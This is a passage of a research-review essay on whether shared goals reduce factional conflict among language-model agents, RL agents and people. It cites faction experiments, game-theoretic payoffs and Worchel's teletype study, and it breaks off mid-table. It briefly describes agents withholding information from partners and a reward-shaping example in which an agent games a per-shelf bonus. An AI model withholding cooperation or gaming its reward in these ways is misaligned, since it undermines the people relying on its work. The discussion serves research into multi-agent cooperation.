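The agreement graph shows how often each agent follows another's vote after receiving a message from it. Suppose agent A messages agent B in four rounds, and in three of the rounds that follow, B votes as A had just voted. The link from A to B then has a weight of 0.75. If links between agents with the same label are stronger on average than links across labels, agents tend to follow others who share their label.

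A lean of this sort isn't enough to make a faction, so Del Giudice and colleagues also look for clusters. They measure the link between two agents by counting matching votes, instead of taking the rate, and adding the two directions together. If B has followed A three times and A has followed B twice, their link is 5. A standard algorithm then divides the agents, without using the labels, into communities with unusually strong internal links.

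The last step compares the communities with the labels, using a score called adjusted mutual information (AMI). It is 1 when the two match exactly and averages about 0 when they match no better than chance. Take nine agents, three each of teal, coral and silver:

| Communities the algorithm finds | AMI |
|---|---|
| Each colour forms its own community | 1 |
| The same, but one coral agent has joined the teals | about 0.7 |
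| The same, but a teal and a coral agent have changed places | 0.44 |
| Each community has one agent of each colour | −0.44 |

Del Giudice and colleagues report factions only when both the lean and the AMI pass their statistical tests.

### Factions follow the label

All 24 experiments with visible family names passed those tests, and none of the 12 with hidden names did. Each experiment had 50 runs. The ranges below cover groups with equal and unequal family sizes:

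| Game and number of agents | Hidden | True family | Shuffled family | Shuffled colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader Election, 9 | 0.05–0.08 | 0.43–0.53 | 0.33–0.35 | 0.28–0.31 |
| Leader Election, 12 | 0.03–0.06 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.18–0.23 | 0.19–0.21 |
| Leader Election, 25 | 0.02–0.03 | 0.24–0.28 | 0.21–0.24 | 0.18–0.21 |
| Exclusion, 9 | 0.04–0.07 | 0.65–0.76 | 0.67–0.69 | 0.76–0.95 |
| Exclusion, 12 | 0.05–0.08 | 0.59–0.62 | 0.58 | 0.72–0.75 |
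| Exclusion, 25 | 0.02–0.04 | 0.55–0.61 | 0.55–0.59 | 0.79–0.84 |

With shuffled family names, every agent's prompt names the wrong family. The factions followed these false names. If models recognised their relatives by writing style, the factions would still have followed the real families. The match between factions and real families was mostly between 0.03 and 0.13. It was higher in two of the nine-agent experiments, where the unequal family sizes made some overlap unavoidable. The agents also seem unable to tell that a name is false. When Del Giudice and colleagues asked falsely labelled models which family they belonged to, 78% of the answers repeated the false name.

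Shuffled colours are fully arbitrary labels, since they don't indicate which model an agent runs on. They produced the clearest factions in Exclusion, so the agents can't be splitting over the reputations of Qwen or Gemma.

The agents may have split because they favoured their own group. Or they may have split because they had to settle on one candidate, had no reason to prefer anyone, and saw labels as an obvious way to start a coalition. In one run, a Qwen model whose prompt called it a Gemma urged others to join "a unified GPT front" against a coalition led by Qwens. Favouritism towards its own group can't explain this, because the model was neither a GPT nor labelled as one.

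If coordination explains the clustering, the shared goal may be part of the cause, because it forces the agents to agree on something. Lee's agents had labels but no joint task, and most showed favouritism without forming clusters. This comparison is only suggestive, because the models and measures also differ. The imitation that Chen found could make any small initial lean larger.

### What the labels cost

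Visible labels made the groups slower and less successful. The table compares runs with hidden labels to runs that showed true family names. Tokens are the word fragments that a model writes. A failed run counts as using every round.

| Task and number of agents | Success, hidden → shown | Rounds, hidden → shown | Thousands of tokens, hidden → shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader Election, 9 | 100% → 96% | 6.9 → 9.8 | 91 → 161 |
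| Leader Election, 12 | 99% → 86% | 7.2 → 10.5 | 114 → 208 |
| Leader Election, 25 | 99% → 84% | 7.9 → 10.9 | 216 → 403 |
| Exclusion, 9 | 100% → 89% | 12.0 → 13.9 | 166 → 227 |
| Exclusion, 12 | 83% → 50% | 17.3 → 18.8 | 219 → 295 |
| Exclusion, 25 | 8% → 0% | 29.9 → 30.0 | 623 → 711 |
| Science questions, 9 | 82% → 75% | 8.4 → 11.0 | 316 → 346 |
| Science questions, 12 | 72% → 64% | 12.6 → 14.5 | 395 → 430 |

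In the last two rows, the agents answer difficult science questions and elect a leader whose answer counts for the whole group. Factions formed here too, with an AMI of 0.28 to 0.40, even though backing an agent of the same family did not help the group answer correctly.

Del Giudice and colleagues report 30% more rounds, 55% more tokens and a fall in success from 96% to 81% across the two games. The success figures don't include the 25-agent Exclusion game, in which hardly any runs succeeded.

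Lee's agents only withheld compliments from outsiders, whereas the groups here failed at something all their members were supposed to want, which comes close to factional conflict. But the labels caused both the factions and the failures, so the experiment doesn't prove that the factions caused the failures. The labels also gave the agents something else to talk about. In the 12-agent games, between 32% and 62% of messages named a model family when true names were visible.

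### Why this can't show whether a shared goal helps

The factions formed among agents that all had the same objective, so a common objective is not enough to prevent them. The experiment can't show whether the objective weakened them, because every condition included it. In 12-agent Exclusion, the AMI with true labels was about 0.6. Without a common objective, it might have been 0.9, which would mean the objective helped a great deal, or 0.3, which would mean it did harm. Researchers could not test this by simply deleting the objective, because the agreement graph is built from votes on how to reach it.

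Agents given a common objective don't always cooperate, even when they aren't divided into groups. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), each agent holds information that others need for their tasks. All of them are instructed to maximise total revenue, and they lose nothing by sending information. Some models reached about 80% of the best possible result, while others stayed below 20%, partly because agents delayed or withheld information. More capable models were not reliably more cooperative. If a shared goal has no effect in a test, the reason may therefore be that the agents never adopted it.

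### A goal almost out of reach

Of these games, the 25-agent Exclusion game has the goal closest to unreachable. The agents have 30 rounds to remove 20 to 22 of the 25. The first removal takes 16 votes, and with five families of five, three whole families have only 15. Only 8 of the 100 runs with hidden labels reached the goal, and no run with visible family names did.

The labelled groups still split, even though their members were pursuing the same almost unattainable goal. Their AMI was 0.55 to 0.61, against 0.02 to 0.04 for the unlabelled groups. This is evidence against a strong version of the hypothesis, that a distant common goal is enough to override labels.

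It provides much less evidence about weaker versions. The prompt included instructions for winning but no hint that the agents almost certainly wouldn't win. Each removal also counted as progress, so the goal was less unreachable than one towards which no progress is possible. The smaller games can't serve as a comparison with a reachable goal, because they had fewer agents and families. As the groups grew from 9 to 25 agents, the AMI in Exclusion fell somewhat with true family names but showed no clear trend with shuffled colours.

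### Threat and friendly contact

None of these agents had a grievance against the other families. In *Realistic threat perception drives intergroup conflict*, Abdurahman, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) gave agents a grievance against another group. They built a virtual town of 25 agents with homes, jobs and memories, and randomly assigned each to Group A or Group B. Throughout three simulated days, they repeatedly inserted statements into the agents' perceptions and memories. Depending on the condition, the statements affirmed or denied that the other group threatened the agents' safety and resources (realistic threat) or their values and traditions (symbolic threat).

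Realistic threat raised the rate of hostile acts about twice as much as symbolic threat, with coefficients of 0.33 and 0.16. Symbolic threat added almost nothing when realistic threat was already present. It worked almost entirely by increasing in-group bias, whereas realistic threat also increased hostility directly. If these results hold more generally, a shared goal should help most when it leads agents to believe that the other group doesn't threaten their interests. Telling them that everyone belongs to one community would address symbolic threat, which is the weaker cause of hostility.

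Agents sometimes dealt with members of the other group without hostility, although nobody had instructed them to. More of this contact in one hour also predicted fewer hostile acts in the next (coefficient −0.46), even while the threat statements continued.

Abdurahman and colleagues describe contact as a buffer. This is plausible, but their evidence doesn't fully support it. They did not set how much contact each agent had, so agents with peaceful plans may simply have had more contact, as may also be true in the non-experimental studies of people. The analysis adjusts for recent hostility and for lasting differences between agents, but it can't rule out this possibility.

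Abdurahman and colleagues used a Mistral model because, in early tests, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 suppressed hostility completely or refused to produce it. Their results therefore describe how hostility develops in a model that will produce it and has been told in its prompt that it is under threat.

An experiment that did manipulate contact had a less encouraging result. *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) simulated a residential block of 32 white and Black households. White households initially moved out faster than Black ones, by 2.4 percentage points per half-year. The researchers then added one sentence to every household's profile and measured the gap again.

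One sentence said that getting to know new neighbours left the family thinking better of them. It narrowed the gap by only 0.3 points, which could be chance, and did not increase contact. Households directed 34% of their main actions towards neighbours, down from 43%. This hardly tests whether contact works, but it suggests that an instruction about contact is a poor way to get agents to meet.

Another sentence, which said that the family and its neighbours counted on one another to look out for the block, comes closer to Sherif's idea of groups needing each other. White departures fell from 5.8% to 4.8% per half-year and Black departures from 3.4% to 2.5%, so the gap hardly changed. Mutual dependence seems to have made both groups more likely to stay without making them behave more alike. Only one sentence clearly narrowed the gap, by 1.7 points. It said that the family wanted its children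 to grow up among different kinds of people. These households weren't fighting and had no goal to reach, so the comparison with Robbers Cave is loose. Still, a direct statement about the other group narrowed the gap more than a statement about needing the neighbours.

### Rivalry that raises cooperation inside the team

Tonini and Galke (2025) found in *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* that competition between groups can make agents more cooperative overall. The title refers to a theory about people, which holds that rivalry between groups and repeated interaction together produce more cooperation than either does alone.

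Six agents played repeated games of the Prisoner's Dilemma in pairs. If both players cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets nothing. The prompts labeled the choices "action_a" and "action_b" so that the models wouldn't react to the word "cooperate".

In the first condition there were no teams, and each agent tried to get the highest personal score. In the second there were two teams of three, agents met only members of the other team, and each tried to win for its team. In the third they met everyone, and the prompt asked for both a high personal score and a high team score. The share of cooperative moves was:

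| Model | No teams | Opposing team only | Teammates and opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 22% | 23% | 32% |
| Phi-4 | 21% | 13% | 43% |
| Cogito | 50% | 59% | 55% |

Qwen3 and Phi-4 cooperated most when both elements were present. Cogito did not show this pattern, but it also did worst on questions about the rules and the state of the game, so it may not have been playing strategically.

Most of the increase came from cooperation between teammates, because the scoring rewards it. Two teammates who both cooperate earn their team 6 points, compared with 5 if one defects and 2 if both do. Against an opponent, defecting always earns the team more. The second condition had no matches between teammates, while 6 of the 15 matches in the third were between teammates. If all matches were equally long and Phi-4 cooperated with opponents only 13% of the time, as in the second condition, it would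 have to cooperate with teammates about 88% of the time to reach an average of 43%.

In the third condition, the agents also cooperated more on the first move of a match, before they knew whom they were facing. Phi-4's rate was 43%, compared with 29% in the other two conditions. An unknown player in the third condition may well be a teammate, which is already a reason to cooperate, though Tonini and Galke find the result especially interesting.

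So the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of rivalry, because the third condition also gave teammates a common score to work for. It may be more useful as evidence that a goal stated in the prompt can increase cooperation among the agents that share it. Only half of the six agents shared each goal, and Tonini and Galke didn't test what would happen if all six worked for one total.

### Sharing the reward

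A reinforcement-learning agent that can't read can only be given a shared goal through its reward. Researchers have usually done this with a common payoff, which gives every agent the same reward no matter which one earned it. In 2022 and 2023, David Radke and others at the University of Waterloo asked whether smaller teams might do better.

Radke, Larson and Brecht (2022), in *Exploring the Benefits of Teams in Multiagent Learning*, had 30 agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma. A player that cooperated lost 1 point and could bring its partner a benefit *b*. Teammates divided their winnings equally, and each agent could see which team its partner belonged to. With five teams of six and *b* = 2, the rewards alone led agents to cooperate with teammates and defect against outsiders, which looks like factional behaviour.

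When *b* was 5, the agents learned to cooperate with outsiders too, although defecting would still have earned their team more points. Radke and colleagues suggest that sharing rewards made them steadier, and that agents who succeeded by cooperating with teammates learned to cooperate in general. Another possibility is that the agents didn't notice they were giving up points. Defecting against an outsider saves 1 point, but split six ways, that adds only 0.17 to an agent's own reward, which also fluctuates with the results of five teammates. If so, better learners would notice the gain and stop cooperating with outsiders.

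Radke, Larson and Brecht (2022), in *The Importance of Credo in Multiagent Learning*, then made sharing a matter of degree. An agent's credo is a set of three weights that add up to 1. They determine how much the agent's reward depends on its own result, its team's and everyone's:

*R* = *ψ* × (own reward) + *φ* × (team's average reward) + *ω* × (whole population's average reward)

Agents are purely selfish when *ψ* = 1 and have a common payoff when *ω* = 1. In nine versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma, agents with a common payoff generally cooperated with agents on every team. Agents that worked only for their own team learned to cooperate in five of the nine versions.

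This is the closest available test of what happens when teams start to share a goal, and sharing one helped. But that result is nearly true by definition, because under a common payoff an agent gains as much from an outsider's point as from a teammate's. The agents also began training with no history. An agent that has already learned to defect against outsiders might take a long time to change, just as the agents in the experiment by Koster and colleagues were slow to unlearn their colour bias.

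### Why full sharing was not always best

In a harder game called Cleanup, a common payoff produced less reward than a mixture. Six agents live beside an orchard and a river. An apple is worth 1 point to the agent that picks it, but apples grow only if someone keeps the river clean, and cleaning pays nothing. With three teams of two, some of the results were:

| Weights (own, team, everyone) | Average reward | Division of labour in a typical run |
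|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1 | 230.3 | Four clean, two pick |
| 0.2, 0, 0.8 | 305.5 | Two clean, four pick |
| 0.2, 0.8, 0 | 299.4 | Two clean, four pick |
| 0.4, 0.6, 0 | 249.8 | Too little cleaning, because some agents free-ride |

Agents with a common payoff earned a quarter less than those that kept a slight interest in their own apples, because too many of them cleaned instead of picking. Every agent would have gained if two of the cleaners had started picking, so the agents had the right incentives but failed to learn to act on them.

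A common payoff is hard to learn from because an agent receives the same amount whether it picks an apple itself or another agent does. Among six agents, that amount is 1/6, or 0.17. Researchers call this difficulty the credit assignment problem, and it gets worse in larger groups. Among 100 agents, each receives only 0.01 per apple, so any one agent's actions hardly affect what it receives. With six agents and weights of 0.2, 0 and 0.8 in the formula, an agent receives 0.2 + 0.8/6 = 0.33 for an apple it picks and 0.13 for one that another agent picks, so it can tell that its own picking made a difference.

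Radke, Larson and colleagues (2023) worked this out more formally in *Towards a Better Understanding of Learning with Multiagent Teams*. Some reward sharing helps, because an agent doing useful work that earns no direct reward, such as cleaning, is more likely to receive a reward while doing it. Each added teammate raises that chance but also makes the agent's reward depend less on its own actions. Beyond some team size, the second effect outweighs the first.

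Merging all teams into one removes the reason to treat outsiders worse, but the merged population may perform badly. Small teams can perform well but still treat each other unfairly. In the earlier Cleanup experiment with three teams of two, one team typically relied on the other two to clean the river.

A common reward also lasts only as long as the agents can't change it. In *Learning to Learn Group Alignment*, Radke and Tilbury (2023) let each agent adjust its own reward weights in steps of 0.2 while it learned to play Cleanup. In preliminary results, agents that started with poor weights moved to better ones, and the population received more reward. This ability helps when the common reward arrives regularly. But if the common reward is given only on success and the goal is never reached, the reward is always zero, and agents free to choose their weights would gain by shifting weight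 to any reward they can get.

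## What makes a goal unreachable and how that changes incentives

Agents that never reach a shared goal may still benefit from working towards it. Their incentives depend on how much they benefit, why the goal is unreachable, and whether they know it is.

Suppose that two groups of agents work in the same archive. They could have an unreachable shared goal of four kinds:

- Known to be impossible: they have to find a letter that both groups know burned years ago.
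- Impossible but believed possible: the letter burned, but neither group has heard about the fire.
- Possible only after their time runs out: they have to catalogue the whole archive, which would take ten years, and the operator will shut them down in a week.
- Endless: they have to keep the catalogue up to date while new documents arrive every day, so they make progress but never finish.

Searching for a burned letter produces nothing useful, whereas keeping a catalogue up to date helps both groups every day. A week of work on a ten-year catalogue has value for agents that can use a partial catalogue or that care about whoever continues the work, but not for agents that only want a finished one.

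### One game with and without a finish

Each group decides whether to contribute. A contribution costs the group that makes it 3 points and is worth 2 points to both groups. If the goal is reachable, it takes contributions from both groups to complete it, and completion pays each of them another 20. One group's payoffs are then:

| Its choice | The other group's choice | Goal reachable | Goal unreachable | Unreachable, contributions worth 4 |
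|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribute | Contribute | 21 | 1 | 5 |
| Contribute | Refuse | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Refuse | Contribute | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Refuse | Refuse | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the goal is reachable, joint work is stable because a group that drops out gets 2 instead of 21. Joint refusal is also stable because a group that contributes alone gets −1 instead of 0. Both outcomes are Nash equilibria, meaning that no group gains by changing only its own choice.

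If the goal is unreachable, a group earns 1 point more by refusing, whatever the other group does. Both groups therefore refuse and get 0, although each would get 1 if neither refused. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma. If the groups are factions, it is also a quiet form of factional conflict, because they block an outcome that would be better for everyone.

If each contribution is worth 4 instead of 2, a group earns 1 point more by contributing, whatever the other group does. Both groups then work together on a goal they will never reach, without needing to trust each other.

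An unreachable goal can support cooperation if progress is valuable enough. Each contribution takes effort valued at 3. If a contribution is worth more than 3 to the group that makes it, that group is always better off contributing. If it is worth between 1.5 and 3 to each group, both gain from joint work, but each is tempted to leave it to the other. If it is worth less than 1.5 to each, the two groups together put in more than they get back, and they are right to refuse. The burned letter falls in this last range, because a goal that everyone knows to be impossible gives nobody a reason to cooperate unless the search itself is useful.

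### Believing in an impossible goal

Groups that don't know about the fire will act as though the goal were reachable, at least for a while. Even a small perceived chance of success can keep two groups working together. When a contribution is worth 2, a group loses 1 point on balance by making one and would gain 20 if the goal were completed. Contributing is therefore worthwhile as long as the group sees at least a 1 in 20 chance that its contribution will complete the goal.

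Failure wears that hope down. Suppose that both groups start out thinking the letter is as likely as not to exist, and that a joint search would find it half the time if it does. They trust each other to search, so they see a 25% chance of success. After each failed search they become more doubtful, and the chance falls to 17%, 10%, 6% and then 3%. They search together four times, and the fifth search is no longer worth it. (Real groups may also react to failure in ways that this calculation leaves out, such as blaming each other.)

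Whether the mistake harms the groups depends on the by-products. If each contribution is worth 2, each group gains 1 point a round that it would have missed without the false belief. If the search produces nothing, each group loses 3 points a round. An operator who deceives agents about a hopeless goal therefore gets a few rounds of cooperation but leaves the agents worse off.

### The argument for a goal that never ends

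Repeated play offers a way out of the dilemma that doesn't rely on anyone being wrong. Suppose that the groups face the unreachable version again and again, with contributions worth 2, and that after each round there is a probability *δ* of another. Each group contributes until the other refuses, and from then on refuses for good. If both follow this rule, each expects to earn

1 + *δ* + *δ*² + … = 1/(1 − *δ*)

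A group that refuses gets 2 points now and nothing afterwards. Contributing is at least as good when 1/(1 − *δ*) ≥ 2, which means *δ* ≥ 1/2. The threat to stop is credible because a group gains nothing by contributing once the other has stopped.

The required future is short, because a probability of 1/2 means only two rounds on average. It is even shorter if progress is worth more. With a cost of 3 and a value *v* between 1.5 and 3, the same calculation gives *δ* ≥ 3/*v* − 1, which is 0.2 when *v* is 2.5.

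If both groups know which round is the last, both refuse in that round, because refusing earns 1 point more and has no later consequences. Nothing they do in the round before can change that, so they refuse then too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) contains a short proof of this for a similar game, in which one agent gives up some of its own payoff to help another.

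The best argument for endless goals is that groups pursuing one always have something to lose if they stop cooperating. If a goal has a known completion date, their reason to cooperate ends on that date. For example, once a stalled truck starts, nobody has to pull it, so threatening to stop pulling has no effect.

A large reward for finishing can, however, hold the groups together until the end date, because joint work in the last round yields 21 and dropping out yields only 2. Cooperation then ends after completion and doesn't have to unravel beforehand. Unravelling is a bigger danger for the one-week catalogue, where work stops on a known day with no bonus. If the agents don't know when the operator will shut them down, their situation is closer to the endless one.

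Marx and Matthews show in *Dynamic Voluntary Contribution to a Public Project* that if there are enough periods and the players are patient, there are equilibria in which they complete a project "eventually or asymptotically". In the asymptotic case, they get ever closer to finishing but never finish.

Even when cooperation is an equilibrium, the groups may not cooperate, because joint refusal is also stable at every value of *δ*. If a group thinks the other is equally likely to follow the rule above or always refuse, it needs *δ* ≥ 2/3 before contributing is worth the risk. If it sees only a one-in-four chance that the other will cooperate, it needs *δ* ≥ 4/5. Groups with a history of raids most need a shared goal, but they also have good reason to expect refusal, so an endless goal is least likely to make them cooperate.

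### What people and language models do when the end is near

People respond to an uncertain end roughly as the theory predicts. *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (Dal Bó, 2005) found that people in laboratory experiments cooperated 9% of the time in a Prisoner's Dilemma played once, and 38% of the time when the probability of another round was 3/4. They also cooperated more in games with an uncertain end than in games of the same expected length with a known end.

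He also compared two sets of payoffs when the probability of another round was 1/2. By the calculation above, cooperation is stable with the first set if that probability is at least 0.45, and with the second only if it is at least 0.54. Both players cooperated in almost 19% of cases with the first set, where cooperation was stable, and in less than 3% with the second.

John Duffy and Jack Ochs ran a game with the same incentives as the archive game but with payoffs on a different scale. According to Dal Bó, their participants cooperated 55% of the time when they kept the same partner and the probability of another round was 0.9, and 6% of the time when they changed partners every round. In large agent populations, an endless goal may therefore do little to encourage cooperation if agents seldom meet the same partners and cannot learn how others have behaved.

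People also have to learn from experience that cooperation is worth more when a game is likely to continue. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled data on 2,415 participants. They estimate that raising the probability of another round from about 0.1 to 0.9 increases cooperation in the opening round by 13 percentage points in a person's first game and by 61 points in the fifteenth.

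Language models vary much more. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models on games including ten-round Prisoner's Dilemmas with an announced end. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than 54% of the time through the ninth round and never in the tenth, much as backward reasoning from the end would suggest. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the last round, while GPT-5 Nano hardly cooperated in any round. People typically cooperate 10 to 20% of the time in the last round.

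An endless goal should make the most difference to a model like Gemini 3 Pro. Opus 4.6 depends on one much less, and GPT-5 Nano might not respond to one at all. All three are older models, and Affonso found that cooperation changes unpredictably from one generation to the next.

Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, directly varied whether players knew when the game would end, using Qwen 2.5 models of different sizes. Four players each had 20 tokens a round, and each token put into a common pot returned 0.4 to every player. This is the same type of dilemma, since the giver loses 0.6 per token while the group gains 0.6. The largest model gave between 1.8 and 3.3 tokens more when the end was uncertain, but it generally didn't give less in an announced last round. The smaller models gave the same whether or not the end was known.

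Teo concludes that the large model recognises the type of game rather than working out what the last round implies. The models' contributions stayed level or rose over the rounds, while people's fell by 0.91 tokens a round. Such models might keep contributing to a hopeless goal long after the point where, by the calculation about the burned letter, they should stop.

In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), models saw the current round number but no information about when the game would end. They cooperated between 89% and 95% of the time through the fifteenth and last round. This is consistent with the argument for endless goals, but it is not much of a test because no version of the game had an announced end.

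### A reward that never arrives

An agent trained by reinforcement learning has to learn from experience that working with others leads to reward. If it is rewarded only for completing the goal and never completes it, it gets no reward to learn from.

The arithmetic is simple in Q-learning, a standard method. The agent keeps an estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*) of how much reward will follow if it takes action *a* in situation *s*. After each step it receives a reward *r*, finds itself in a new situation *s*′, and corrects the estimate:

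*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← *Q*(*s*, *a*) + *α* × [*r* + *γ* × (highest *Q* in *s*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)]

Here *α* is the size of the correction and *γ*, between 0 and 1, is the weight on later reward. If every estimate starts at 0 and *r* is always 0, the bracketed term is always 0. The estimates therefore never change, and the agent gains no reason to help the other group however long it trains.

The same thing happens when developers train language models by reinforcement learning. In a common method called GRPO, the model attempts a task several times, and training makes the attempts that scored above average more likely. If they all score zero, none is above average, so none becomes more likely. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same point about several related methods. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a real case in which the reward stayed at 0.000 for 156 training steps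 because the task was far beyond the model.

In the archive game, an agent loses 3 points every time it contributes. If searching brings it no benefit, it will learn to refuse to contribute, which is worse than learning nothing.

Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, tested ways to train a model that never earns a reward. They asked a small model to find a path through a star-shaped network with ten arms, each ten steps long, a task it could not do at first. Methods that reward individual steps failed because they judge a step by whether it makes success more likely, and the model never succeeded. Taking those judgements from stronger models provided a training signal, but the model still didn't learn and often just repeated characters.

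Mixing in an easier version, with five arms of five steps, worked. When the easier networks had only two arms, or arms of only two steps, the model learned shortcuts that didn't carry over.

*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports more success with a cruder measure of progress. The model wrote programs and got credit for each test a program passed, which was enough for it to start learning. The researchers then went back to rewarding only programs that passed every test.

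The model could eventually solve all of these hard tasks, and none involved rival groups. For an unreachable shared goal, the nearest equivalent would be smaller joint tasks that the groups can finish. Those might well teach the groups to work together, but then the reachable tasks would have caused the cooperation, as they may have at Robbers Cave.

### Progress signals and what they can't change

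Developers often add a bonus for progress, a practice called reward shaping. A carelessly designed bonus distorts behaviour. For example, an agent that earns a point for each shelf it catalogues could keep emptying and refilling the same shelf to collect more points.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that avoids this. The designer gives every situation *s* a number Φ(*s*), its potential, such as the number of catalogued shelves. Moving from *s* to *s*′ then earns the agent an extra

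*F* = *γ*Φ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

With *γ* = 1, the agent gains a point for cataloguing a shelf and loses it for undoing the work. Ng and colleagues proved that such bonuses never change which policy is best, but that other bonuses for moving between situations can change it.

The proof for several agents rests on a cancellation. Over a long run, the bonuses add up to

[*γ*Φ(*s*₁) − Φ(*s*₀)] + *γ*[*γ*Φ(*s*₂) − Φ(*s*₁)] + … = −Φ(*s*₀)

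Every potential except the first is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels out. The total bonus therefore depends only on where the agent started and can't favour one policy over another. Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, conclude that the Nash equilibria stay the same however many agents receive such bonuses. Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2011) independently proved a similar result.

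The bonuses can still affect which equilibrium the agents find. Devlin and Kudenko had two agents learn a game in which one of them could choose a safe 9 points for both or a gamble. The gamble gave each agent 10 points if they then made matching choices and −10 if they didn't. Without bonuses, the agents learned to match 72% of the time. Bonuses that encouraged matching raised this to 100%. Bonuses that encouraged a mismatch lowered it to 0%, but the agents settled on the safe 9 points instead of mismatching, because a mismatch is not an equilibrium. They learned to mismatch only when they received a plain bonus for doing so, which broke Ng's rule.

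In the archive game, progress signals therefore help most when the goal is reachable. Joint work and joint refusal are then both stable, and a good signal can steer the agents towards joint work. If the goal is unreachable, the groups meet only once and contributions are worth 2, joint refusal is the only stable outcome, and no signal of this kind can change that. In repeated play with a long enough future, joint work is stable again, so a signal could help the agents settle on it.

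There is an exception when a run stops after *N* steps. Grześ (2017) shows in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* that the bonuses then add up to *γ*^*N* Φ(*s*_*N*) − Φ(*s*₀). The first term depends on where the agents end up, so it can change their incentives and even create a new equilibrium. To prevent this, the designer must set the potential of the final situation to zero, which takes back any credit the agents have accumulated.

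Suppose that each contribution raises both groups' potential by 2 and the operator stops the run after one round. If the designer leaves the potential in place, each contribution is worth 4 to each group, and contributing becomes the better choice. If the designer resets it to zero, each contribution is worth 2 and both groups refuse. Ng and colleagues wanted to protect the original incentives, but a designer trying to reduce conflict between factions may want to change them, which requires rewarding progress directly or having the groups share rewards. The agents will then pursue whatever the designer measures, so a group that earns points per shelf may catalogue the shelves badly.

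### Wanting the same thing done differently

Agents that agree on a goal can still fight about how to reach it. Suppose the archive goal is reachable, but one group wants to catalogue by date and the other by subject, and they complete it only if both use the same system. If they complete it, the group whose system they used receives 25 and the other receives 15.

Each group would rather yield than fail, but would much rather the other yielded. If both contribute, a group that insists on its own system gets 26 points when the other yields and 1 when it doesn't. A group that yields gets 16 if the other insists and 1 if both yield. Insisting is better unless the group thinks the other is more than 62.5% likely to insist as well. If each group expects the other to yield, both will insist and end up with 1 point each.

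Some evidence suggests that language models have trouble agreeing on how to pursue a goal they share. The agents that split along family lines in the leader elections all had the same objective but disagreed about whom to elect. Teo cites work by Akata and colleagues (2025) in which a capable model did well in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma but failed at a game in which both players want to coordinate but prefer different ways of doing it.

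The objection is sound, and it applies to both reachable and unreachable goals. An endless goal has one advantage, which is that the groups can take turns, with dates this month and subjects the next. They can't do that with a goal they complete only once. But groups that pursue an impossible goal never get a result that would show whose method was better, so their argument could continue for as long as they believe in the goal.

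### A goal in a prompt is an instruction

The other objection is more serious because it concerns whether this arithmetic applies to language-model agents. A reinforcement-learning agent's rewards change its policy. When a language model is given a prompt in which completion is worth 20 points, it receives no points, and nothing inside it changes if it succeeds or fails. The number is part of an instruction, and the model's training determines how it responds to such text.

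Affonso's results support this. The models received the same payoffs in the Prisoner's Dilemma, yet their cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. The company that trained a model explained more of the variation than the model's size or reasoning ability did. If the stated payoffs worked like rewards, models that are all competent at strategic games should have behaved more alike. The payoffs did have some influence, since Gemini 3 Pro's sudden defection in the last round is hard to explain otherwise, but they are only one influence among several.

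This partly favors the hypothesis, because a language-model agent doesn't need a reward to keep going. A reward that never arrives therefore doesn't affect it in the same way. The goal stays in its prompt on every turn, whether or not anyone has made progress, and a model that tends to comply may keep contributing when one that weighs its own payoff would refuse. But a model could also refuse when contributing is clearly in its interest. The archive game predicts what a well-trained reinforcement-learning agent will learn to do, while for a language model it is a baseline for comparing behavior.

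The difference disappears if the developer later trains the language model on the outcomes of its joint work. The goal in the prompt then becomes a source of reward, and if the model is rewarded only for completing an unreachable goal, it learns nothing about cooperation from the training.

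## What happens when groups pursue a shared goal and fail

Payoffs can show whether groups have a reason to keep working on a goal they never reach, but not how they will treat each other after failing. Every joint task at Robbers Cave succeeded, so Sherif couldn't tell whether the boys became friendlier because they worked together or because they succeeded. In the 1970s the psychologist Stephen Worchel separated these explanations by making some groups fail.

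### Two teams and a teletype

Worchel, Virginia Andreoli and Robert Folger ran the first of these experiments and published it in a journal in 1977. *The Effect of Types of Previous Interaction and Success of Combined Effort* (Worchel, 1973), an earlier version, gives the full figures. The participants were 494 students at the University of North Carolina, who came in sessions of eight to twelve and believed they were simulating industrial work under pressure. Each drew a slip of coloured paper that assigned them to the Red or the Blue group, so the group names were arbitrary.

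In the first stage, the two groups worked in separate rooms. They planned treatment for a troubled boy, then made as many words as they could from the letters of "industriously". Each task had a prize of 50 cents a person. In some sessions, the groups competed for the prize. In others, the experimenter combined their work so that they would win or lose together. In the rest, each group tried to meet a standard by itself. The experimenter did not tell the groups how they had done.

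In the second stage, all the students in a session worked as one group. They wrote a slogan for a toothpaste and then divided trucks among drivers. For each task, either everyone would get 50 cents or nobody would. The experimenter typed each solution into a teletype and pretended to receive a verdict, which actually came from a random schedule. Of the 50 sessions analyzed, half passed both tasks and half failed both. For the groups that failed, the goal was unreachable because nothing they wrote could have passed, but they didn't know this.

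After each stage, the students rated how much they liked each person in the room, from 1 (liked very much) to 31 (disliked very much). These are the average ratings of the other group. The "before" figures are the final ratings plus the printed changes.

| First stage | Joint tasks | Before | After | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups cooperated | Succeeded | 12.2 | 9.4 | 2.8 |
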